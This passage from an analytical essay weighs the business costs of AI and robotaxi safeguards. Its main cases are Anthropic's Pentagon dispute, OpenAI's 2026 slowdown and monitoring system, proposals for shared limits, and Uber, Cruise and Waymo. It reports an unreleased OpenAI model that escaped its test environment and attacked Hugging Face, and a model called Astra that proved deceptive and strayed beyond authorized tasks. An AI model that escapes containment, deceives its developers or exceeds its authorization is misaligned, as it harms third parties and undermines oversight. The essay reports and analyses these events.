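If the refusal had attracted enough new consumer subscribers, their payments would have made up for the lost contract. At $20 a month, a subscriber brings in $240 a year, so Anthropic would have needed about 417,000 extra subscribers for a full year to replace $100 million in revenue, and more than 8 million to replace $2 billion. Free sign-ups alone wouldn't have been enough, because free users cost money to serve and many never pay.

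Even the government kept some ties with the company. Anthropic announced its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work in April and gave government partners access. Amodei had what the company called "productive and constructive" talks with White House officials on April 17, and according to news reports from around that time, the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying the model. The agencies presumably wanted it because it was good at finding security flaws. Their interest is better evidence about Mythos than about the refusal, and a company with a weaker product might have remained an outcast.

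### Whether the refusal was a business decision

Anthropic does not appear to have claimed a business reason for refusing. It told the Pentagon that dropping the limits would contradict its values and "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created the company. Any manufacturer might make Amodei's point about reliability if it thought its product unfit for a job, but he based it on the danger to soldiers and civilians. Anthropic brought up its revenue only afterwards, in court, to show how much the punishment was hurting it.

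A business case for refusing would have been hard to make on February 26. Anthropic knew about Hegseth's threat, so it was risking much more than one contract. If, to use invented numbers, a lasting blacklisting would cost $3 billion and had a one-in-three chance of surviving in court, the expected loss would be $1 billion, plus up to $200 million for the contract. To break even, the refusal would have had to bring in about $1.2 billion in profit from new customers, or prevent a loss of that size from angry staff and existing customers.

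Nobody could estimate those benefits with much confidence, and investors disagreed at the time. In Bloomberg's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business*, one investor said that some backers feared the company would look hostile and anti-American, while others supported it whatever it chose. Several investors said that those who disagreed with Amodei were keeping quiet because he controlled the company so firmly.

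Anthropic still had a reasonable commercial argument for refusing. Giving way might have driven away employees who had joined because of its principles, and encouraged the Pentagon to demand more. Anthropic's lawyers could also see that the Pentagon's threats contradicted each other. But the legal risk turned out to be real, since the government won in Washington. A purely commercial adviser could have recommended either course in February, though most would probably have pressed for a compromise.

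The refusal looks commercially safer in hindsight because Lin blocked the harshest measures and Anthropic continued to grow. Neither outcome was certain when Amodei decided. The Pentagon dispute is therefore a poor example of a safeguard that is obviously good for business. Anthropic kept the limits even though it lost identifiable business by doing so and had a commercial reason to drop them.

### What Anthropic's growth cannot show

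Anthropic's valuation of more than $1.5 trillion by November 2026 does not by itself show that the refusal did the company no harm, or that it helped. The government made a version of the no-harm argument in court, telling Lin that the company's valuation had risen and that it was still speaking freely. She replied that this reflected her injunction, which had restored the position before the ban. The injunction explains why Anthropic avoided a loss, but not why its value rose.

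Better products are a more likely reason for the growth, as they were for Anthropic's gains in 2025, and the company released stronger models throughout the year. Suppose, again with invented figures, that revenue rose from $10 billion to $28 billion, or 180%. The dispute would have cost Anthropic $2 billion in revenue if it would otherwise have reached $30 billion, but added $1 billion if it would otherwise have reached only $27 billion.

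Customers' stated reasons are more useful than the totals. The financial technology company that halved its contract said why, so the $5 million loss is better evidence that the refusal hurt Anthropic's business than overall growth, however large, is that it helped. Comparable evidence of a gain would be customers who bought Claude because of the refusal and would otherwise have chosen a rival.

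## OpenAI's 2026 slowdown and its call for shared rules

Developers seldom publish how much a safeguard burdens their work. OpenAI came closest in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into another company's systems. It disclosed how much computing power its new monitoring used and which training it had interrupted. By the end of November, it was asking for shared rules that would place similar burdens on its rivals.

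### The break-in at Hugging Face

During testing in the summer of 2026, the model got out of its test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model at the time. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

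OpenAI had focused its internal monitoring on the models its own staff were using and on its most advanced reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward for success. It considered these the riskiest activities and did not monitor all other runs in which a model could use tools. Monitoring everything would have taken more computing power, so cost may have been a factor, but Pachocki said the reason was a bad forecast.

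On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company nevertheless paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

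### What OpenAI stopped

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored code execution in a more limited and secure form, then reviewed each kind of work separately. On August 18, a significant number of Astra and cybersecurity workloads still had to be moved to better-protected systems.

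The two-week pause that made the headlines covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. The company spent the time strengthening its research environments, attacking them to find weaknesses and extending its monitoring. It kept selling its existing models and continued some other research.

OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tried smaller ones and looked for evidence that the resulting models behaved as intended. In August, it gave no end date for the hold. Outsiders can't easily estimate how much money the delay cost, because they don't know when the run would otherwise have started or whether the computers set aside for it did other useful work.

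OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of that cost and delay came from adding protections late, rather than from caution itself. The company was halting research partly to install protections it had previously left out, and the halt might have been shorter, or unnecessary, if it had installed them earlier.

### What the 20% covers

OpenAI's new monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who should stop the activity unless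 they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

OpenAI requires this for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Since August 7, it has required this whenever Astra uses tools.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, though the figure varies considerably between workloads. Inference means running a model to produce output, rather than adjusting its weights. Constantin overstates the figure by calling it "a fifth of the machine", because it is not a share of OpenAI's total computing power or its budget.

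If *m* is the share of a company's computing power used for monitored inference, monitoring raises its total computing needs by 0.2 × *m*. A company with a 30% share would need 6% more computing power, and one with a 5% share would need 1% more. If the company can't get more computers, output from the monitored part falls by a sixth, because a cluster that could previously do 120 units of work now does 100 and spends the other 20 on monitoring.

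Whether this pays depends on what the monitoring prevents. If, to use made-up figures, a quarter's monitoring cost $30 million and a break-in cost OpenAI $600 million in halted research, investigations and claims, monitoring would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a break-in that quarter by at least five percentage points. One incident is weak evidence for any probability, but a reduction of that size is plausible for a company that has just had one. The calculation leaves out harm to others, such as any damage to Hugging Face that OpenAI doesn't pay for.

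### The model OpenAI shelved

Astra went on sale as GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, less than four weeks after OpenAI said it was slowing the release. A limited set of organizations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the most powerful cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

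Reuters reported on September 28, following a story in The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said Astra had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that Astra was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized.

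This decision kept a product off the market, so it is better evidence of commercial restraint than an interruption to research. But releasing the model may not have been more profitable. A business that asks an AI agent to reconcile its accounts doesn't want one that lies about what it did or alters the payroll on its own initiative. Those faults endanger the public and also make a bad product. Selling the model could have brought OpenAI refunds, lawsuits and another incident to explain.

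OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the gap in its planned releases was probably a month or two. OpenAI lost the money it had spent on any of the shelved model's training that it couldn't reuse, plus the profit from any customers who went elsewhere in the meantime.

### Customers, capacity and a share listing

There don't seem to be public figures on how many customers OpenAI lost or kept because of the slowdown. The best indirect evidence is that Mowshowitz attributed Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to competition from OpenAI, which paused its training and delayed Astra that same quarter. OpenAI might have taken even more business without the interruptions, but it evidently remained a serious competitor.

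OpenAI also halted new sign-ups for ChatGPT Pro, its premium subscription. The halt alone isn't evidence that monitoring used too much computing capacity, because demand for a popular model can use up a company's spare capacity by itself. But monitoring does cost more when computers are scarce. A company with idle machines pays little more than the electricity to run it, while a company whose machines are all busy has to displace research or paying customers and loses whatever those would have earned.

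OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public add to the pressure. They also feature in the dispute over whether it disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models and designed ways to contain them. According to Constantin, the Financial Times reported that the change came at the end of July, weeks after the break-in, and that the company called it streamlining before a share listing. Senior staff in existing teams took over the areas the team had covered, with separate people responsible for biological risk and cybersecurity, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

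OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team, saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. In both accounts, specialists work on separate risks, so the disagreement is partly about whether they still make up a team. Constantin worried that no single team now had an overall view of the risks.

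If the newspaper is right, OpenAI weakened one safeguard for a business reason in the same weeks that it spent heavily to strengthen others. Combining risk work with research might improve the risk work, because the people assessing a danger would be closer to those building the model. But tidying up the organization before a share sale is a poor reason to break up a team that assesses catastrophic risk, unless the company can show that the new arrangement catches at least as many dangers.

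### The case for shared thresholds

OpenAI began to campaign for common rules in September. Its head of global affairs set out the company's position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI wanted Congress to impose mandatory safety requirements based on what a model can do, and it supported state laws until Congress acted. It endorsed four California bills, including one on independent organizations that assess AI risks and another on AI auditors, and said it had changed its mind about some of the bills because of the recent jump in capabilities. It also wanted the leading companies to start on voluntary standards at once.

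On November 30 the company proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, argued that developers could keep building smarter AI under such limits. The limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. Altman and Brockman worried that people might be unable to control even a perfectly well-behaved system if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

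OpenAI's economic argument is a version of the collective-action argument Anthropic used to justify its February rewrite. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that if several companies follow the same rule, each knows what the others must do before they can proceed. OpenAI says its pause in training and evaluating its most capable models hurt it competitively.

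Shared rules would remove only some of the cost of safeguards. Suppose a developer spends $20 million on monitoring and waits a month before releasing a model. If it waits alone, it loses another $100 million because customers move to a rival, but if every developer waits, it loses only $10 million. A common rule saves it $90 million, but it still spends the $20 million on monitoring. The argument for shared rules is therefore much stronger for delays than for monitoring, whose direct cost is the same whatever competitors do. Monitoring can still weaken a company's competitive position indirectly, because it leaves less computing power for research.

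Lehane also described strong safeguards as part of the infrastructure that widespread adoption of AI requires, which is a business case for them. If customers won't adopt AI they distrust, a developer with good safeguards should get some of the benefit of its safeguards even if no law requires them. It wouldn't get all of the benefit, because a disaster at a careless company can make people distrust careful ones too. A common rule could protect the industry's shared reputation, but it wouldn't excuse a company for neglecting its own reputation.

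### How to measure a threshold

A shared limit needs a measurement that competing companies will accept. Pachocki proposed perplexity in October and warned that research by AI systems could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027, according to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a test text of *N* tokens it is

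exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token before seeing it. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. One that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better.

Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and rivals could measure it on the same text. But their models divide text into tokens differently, so they would need a common unit, and they would have to keep the test text out of their training data. A larger problem is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its model became far more dangerous.

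OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests, and it has published how its own scores changed over time. It wants the first safety check to test how well people can monitor a model. It has left open where the first threshold should be and what a developer would have to do to pass, and those details would determine how much anyone had to slow down. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, had already called for common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. Companies could probably agree on those sooner than on a limit.

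### Amodei's plan for legislation

On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei published an outline for a federal law. The law would require developers to assess risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. It would also restrict how quickly developers could use a new model to build the next one, and slow progress at the frontier more generally.

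The restriction on building successors is meant to stop AI systems from improving themselves without effective human control. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop another. The government could block training or release. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

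Amodei still rejects a general pause. He thinks it would be infeasible, would sacrifice large benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He believes developers can build powerful AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. His plan would therefore let companies keep competing but set a minimum wait before they use one generation of models to build the next.

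Unlike the companies' voluntary promises, a law would be enforceable. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12. On September 29 they signed an accord at the White House, agreeing to police themselves. By early December, VandeHei and Allen wrote, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. Any signatory that finds the accord too costly can apparently ignore it without penalty.

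### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to shut out competitors. He argued that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

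The fixed costs of complying with safety rules weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A $20 million annual audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Safety rules could therefore raise a dominant company's profits by keeping competitors out, even if its executives sincerely wanted the rules for other reasons.

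However, not every safeguard works like an audit. The computing cost of OpenAI's monitoring grows with the amount of inference, so a small developer would spend a similar percentage of its much smaller computing bill on monitoring. It would still have to build or buy the monitoring system, which is closer to a fixed cost. A waiting period most affects the developer with a new model ready, often one of the leaders.

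Lehane's answer is to exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. That should work at first, but Lehane also expects other developers' models to approach today's frontier, and a fixed capability threshold would then begin to cover smaller companies. Congress could raise the threshold as the leading developers advanced, but that would exempt models as dangerous as those that had originally alarmed it. Supporters of regulation already worry about such models, particularly those that people can download and alter.

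Parts of Amodei's plan don't fit the accusation well. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants developers to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the law. A company seeking protection from competition and lawsuits would more naturally ask for one national rule and immunity for following it. Anthropic could still gain from the rest of the plan, so Congress would have to check how each requirement affects smaller rivals instead of judging the plan by anyone's motives.

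### The antitrust problem

Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also violate American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the few companies that build the best models agree to release new ones less often, they limit supply, as a cartel does to keep prices high.

The large developers asked for an exemption from antitrust law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington provided better leadership. From the right, the Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) also carried the complaint that the companies were pretending they needed antitrust law suspended so that they could "form a cartel".

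Good intentions might not protect AI developers from antitrust law if they coordinate on safety. In 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Court reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, and that an industry couldn't decide competition was too dangerous.

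The legal risk depends on the proposal. Agreeing on a way to measure perplexity is probably much safer than agreeing on release dates. A waiting period imposed by Congress would avoid most of the risk, because companies would be following a law rather than an agreement with each other. The voluntary standards that OpenAI wants to begin "with or without government support" carry more risk if they limit when companies can train or release models. A company can still act alone, since it doesn't need anyone's agreement to pause its own training.

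### Restraint before any agreement

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks made that last point in September, when he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. OpenAI had just shown that they didn't. It had paused training, accepted the cost of monitoring and delayed Astra before Congress or its rivals had agreed to anything, and later that month it shelved a model. OpenAI did all this and was still releasing leading products in November, which is evidence against the claim that competition makes all restraint impossible.

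The narrower claim that long restraint is too expensive for one company could still be true. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Astra's delay was also a matter of weeks. A company might survive either but lose its position if it stopped for a year. OpenAI was also reacting to a break-in, and its framework required stronger protections for a Critical model during development. After an incident like that, carrying on as before would have been commercially dangerous too. Outsiders can therefore learn rather little from OpenAI's conduct about how much profit it would give up for safety before anything had gone wrong.

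OpenAI's rivals did not necessarily use the interruption to get ahead. Anthropic later delayed its own next model, though both companies may have been responding to similar evidence about what their systems could do. Their employees may also have pushed for caution. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at both companies thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. A developer that competes for researchers has a commercial reason to be cautious if it wants to keep those employees.

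A unilateral pause can also be temporary. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Irving (2026) responds to the writer Scott Alexander's argument against unilateral pauses by defending one that a company defines for itself and ends if others don't follow. The company would move its researchers to safety work and products instead of dismissing them, so it would keep earning money and could resume training. Irving doesn't think a promise to pause only if rivals do is clearly better, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had met the condition, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

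Anthropic now voluntarily waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Amodei's proposed law would require a wait at least four times as long. Competition may explain some of the difference, since Anthropic was evidently willing to accept the shorter wait even if its rivals did not. Practical problems may also explain some of it, because Anthropic had only begun to work out such a policy.

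OpenAI has made promises that don't mention rivals. Lehane wrote that the company would slow or stop work on systems it couldn't sufficiently safeguard when going ahead posed an unacceptable risk. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman went further in November, writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. If OpenAI means this, it is still bound by the promise when a competitor's refusal to accept shared limits makes restraint more expensive.

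## Self-driving cars: Uber, Cruise and Waymo

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks, and their commercial effects may take years to appear. The makers of self-driving cars have a longer record. Uber, Cruise and Waymo all put AI in charge of cars on American streets, hoping to build a business in driverless taxis, or robotaxis. Some were more careful than others. Uber and Cruise each had a notorious crash and later gave up, while Waymo is still growing. But the companies also differed in money, technology and luck, so these outcomes alone don't show that caution was the better business.

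### The backups Uber removed

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own automated driving system to the car, a Volvo, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

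The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It labeled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the system discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict that she was walking into the car's path. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

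The system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent stops. If the hardest braking Uber allowed couldn't prevent a collision, the car would only slow gradually and sound an alert. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent about a third of the drive looking down. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

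Uber had removed two safeguards that might have helped. One was Volvo's automatic emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians but was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times, varying how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research in Britain repeated the crash on a closed course with a motorized dummy, the standard Volvo also either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

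Uber had two technical reasons for switching the brake off. Its radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system might misread the other's signals, and the car had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. Both problems were real, but Uber and Volvo solved them within nine months of the crash. Uber changed its radars' frequency, and the companies agreed on when each system would take priority. Uber could probably have kept the brake if it had done this work earlier.

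The other safeguard was a second employee. Until the fall of 2017, one person watched the road while another recorded events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. It employed 254 operators in Tempe. If each cost $60,000 a year, an invented figure, doubling their number would have cost about $15 million a year. Transport Topics reported that Uber's research division spent $129 million in the second quarter of 2018. At that rate, the extra operators would have cost about 3% of the division's annual spending.

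Other companies, including Cruise, used two operators, according to Fortune (2019), so Uber could hardly have blamed its rivals for this change. It also had reason to worry about leaving one person unsupervised. Managers seldom watched the recordings from the cameras facing the operators, but in less than a year they had caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was also its safety manager.

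The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor, along with the woman's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight. Switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking broke no federal safety standard, because none required cars to have it.

### What the crash cost Uber

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona suspended its permission a week later. When Uber resumed in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept Volvo's automatic braking system on and installed cameras that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. A year later it was still testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

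Even after the crash, investors valued Uber's self-driving unit at $7.25 billion in 2019. The value had fallen to $4 billion by December 2020, when Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, a self-driving start-up, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020). Uber disclosed in its *Form 8-K* (2020) that it would invest $400 million in Aurora and expected to own about 26% of the company.

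The fatal crash in Tempe kept Uber's self-driving cars off the road for nine months and probably lost the company its place among the leaders. But Uber might well have sold the self-driving unit even without the crash. The unit lost about $500 million in 2019 on revenue of $42 million, according to Business Insider, and the pandemic then damaged the taxi business that was paying for it.

### Cruise's race to expand

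General Motors bought Cruise in 2016. Cruise spent $728 million in 2018, more than Uber spent on self-driving cars, Carrier Management (2019) reported. By the time Cruise was expanding beyond San Francisco, GM was putting in $2 billion a year. In November 2022 GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told investors that the company would not "constrain the commercialization because we have the lead right now", according to Axios' *Cruise, Waymo push robotaxis amid doubts about self-driving tech* (2022). Barra treated Cruise's lead as a reason to keep going, whereas under Anthropic's safety policy a clear lead is a reason to wait when the danger is great enough.

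Cruise planned to enter Phoenix and Austin by the end of that year and several more cities in 2023, and to reach $1 billion in revenue in 2025. According to Transport Topics' *GM’s Cruise Pushes Past Glitches to Map Robotaxi Expansion*, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that the obstacle to faster growth was how quickly GM could build cars, not whether the technology was safe enough. The company kept expanding during a federal safety investigation.

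Moving quickly made some commercial sense. Cruise earned little compared with what it spent, so each year of delay cost GM about $2 billion more, and the first service in a city might win customers who would be hard to lure away. By the fall of 2023 Cruise had nearly 1,000 cars. It had also received a warning. InsideEVs reported that after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck that August, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its fleet on the road, and it did.

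### What Cruise told regulators

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over, and the car dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 mph. The car was already in the outermost lane and had no need to pull over, but it did so partly because of an error in its map.

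Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what it had told officials, and published the findings. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the crash. Cruise planned to play a video of the crash and answer questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision. The law firm found no proof that they had meant to mislead anyone, but it called the state's later suspension of Cruise a "self-inflicted wound".

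In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, a false written report with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. According to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the agency had required a description of what happened after the crash, and Cruise left out the dragging. The admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion, though the firm concentrated on the meetings and prosecutors on the written report. Cruise also sent NHTSA the full video that day, so it can't have expected to hide the dragging from the agency for long.

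Prompt reporting is a safeguard because it lets regulators stop other cars with the same fault. In this case it would have done Cruise almost no harm beyond embarrassment. The business case for it was therefore much clearer than the case for expanding more slowly, which would have meant giving up revenue and perhaps Cruise's lead.

### Why the permit mattered more than the fines

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 22 days after the crash, and set no end date. According to CBS News, it found that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, so it might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had given an honest account. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, but it could no longer sell driverless rides in California. The California Public Utilities Commission's permission to carry passengers depended on the DMV's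 permit, according to the commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023). Cruise then grounded its cars nationwide. Vogt resigned in November, nearly a dozen other executives left, and the company announced layoffs.

The money Cruise paid over the crash was small by comparison:

- $112,500 to the utilities commission, the maximum for 15 days of withholding information, according to Claims Journal (2024);
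- $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete reports, according to The Verge Today (2024);
- $500,000 as a criminal fine;
- $8 million to the injured woman, according to SFist (2024).

These payments add up to about $10.1 million, less than two days of GM's funding at $2 billion a year. A company weighing only fines and compensation against the value of staying ahead would have had good reason to hurry. Losing the permits was far more expensive, because Cruise had to stop selling rides while GM kept paying for its engineers and cars. In December 2024 GM stopped funding robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money it would need to expand the business. The suspension had made both problems worse, though GM had other uses for $2 billion a year and might have ended the funding anyway.

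The penalty came quickly because a crash on a city street leaves an injured person, witnesses and recordings, and because the DMV already had the power to withdraw permission. But the agency said it had to ask for the full video and got it ten days later, according to LAist. The DMV still acted far faster than Britain's regulator has in the Grok case.

### Waymo's slower path

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, began as a Google project in 2009. In *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale* (2025), Parker, Guerrero and Melendez contrast Waymo's caution with Cruise's attempt to spread across the country as fast as possible. The difference was one of degree, since in late 2022 Waymo was also expanding in San Francisco and Phoenix and had chosen Los Angeles as its third market. In 2023, both companies' cars stalled at intersections and blocked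 emergency vehicles.

Waymo grew large despite its caution. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo says its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 (Chowdhry, 2026, *Waymo*). Three months later the total exceeded 220 million, and Waymo was adding more than 4 million miles a week, according to EVwire.

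Waymo has also had safety failures and investigations. It recalled its software in February 2024, after two cars hit the same towed pickup truck in Phoenix, and again in December 2025, after cars drove past school buses that had stopped for children. Both times it updated the software and kept operating. A fault or a federal inquiry is therefore not enough to ruin a robotaxi company.

### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

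To measure its safety, Waymo compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The reduction is

1 − *c* / (*m* × *h*),

where *c* is the number of Waymo crashes, *m* is the miles driven and *h* is the human crash rate per mile. Through March 2026, Waymo reported 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or 45 fewer than expected. Those two figures imply that human drivers would have had about 48 such crashes and Waymo had about three. With so few crashes, chance matters a good deal. A rough calculation puts the true reduction anywhere from 82% to 99%. The estimate for all crashes with injuries is steadier, because there were many more of them. Waymo reported 82% fewer, which implies about 155 crashes instead of 860.

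The human crash rate is harder to establish than Waymo's. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's staff, derives it from state mileage figures and crashes reported to the police. The study covered 56.7 million Waymo miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark. But people don't report every minor crash to the police, while self-driving companies report many of theirs to the government, so a fair comparison has to count only crashes of similar severity.

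The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, made that adjustment independently. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, it estimated that only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated cars were serious enough for a police report. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these more serious crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo reports larger reductions, perhaps because the IIHS included crashes in which nobody was hurt.

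Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan considers Waymo's mileage large enough for direct comparisons with human drivers, according to ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data*. But the human average includes old cars without modern safety technology, according to the same article. Some of Waymo's advantage may come from driving newer cars, so a comparison with people in new cars would be more informative.

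None of these studies shows that Waymo was safer than Cruise. The IIHS calculated a crash rate only for Waymo, because it had no mileage figures for the other companies.

### Whether caution won

Waymo's success fits the theory that caution is good business, but there are several other possible explanations. One is that Alphabet could afford to wait. Waymo needed years of funding before it had much to sell, and a poorer company with the same principles might have gone bankrupt. Money can't be the whole explanation, though, since GM was spending $2 billion a year on Cruise. Continued funding from Alphabet wasn't guaranteed either. In 2022 an activist investor was pressing Alphabet to reduce its losses on self-driving cars.

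Waymo may also have had better technology. LAist cites reports that Cruise's cars had difficulty detecting children and that remote workers had to intervene every 2.5 to 5 miles. If Cruise had moved more slowly, it might have avoided the October crash and still lost to a better product. But weaker software was a reason for Cruise to be more careful, so it doesn't justify how fast the company moved.

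Luck explains Cruise's failure better than it explains Waymo's record. Suppose that any company's robotaxis have a crash as damaging as Cruise's once every 20 million miles on average, a rate invented for illustration. A company that drives 5 million miles then has about a one-in-five chance of at least one such crash, so Cruise could have been unlucky. But a company that drives 220 million miles should expect 11 such crashes. Waymo has had serious crashes, but none has shut it down, which is hard to attribute to luck alone.

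Careful companies also failed when they ran out of money or patience, and anyone who looks only at Waymo misses them. Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in late 2022, although Argo had not had a disaster like Uber's or Cruise's. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, thought that profitable self-driving cars on a large scale were "a long way off". Uber was also cautious by the time it sold its self-driving unit, with two people in each car and a limit of 25 mph.

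The histories are stronger evidence that recklessness hurts a company than that caution helps one. Cruise's conduct after the crash almost certainly hurt its business, and Uber saved little by removing its second operators. The histories also give some reason to doubt that a careful company must match a faster rival. Barra claimed the lead for Cruise in November 2022, and Cruise was off the road within a year. But Waymo benefited from Cruise's collapse, which nobody could have counted on. If Cruise had avoided a bad crash for a few more years, it might have taken many of the customers Waymo has now.

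## When keeping safeguards pays
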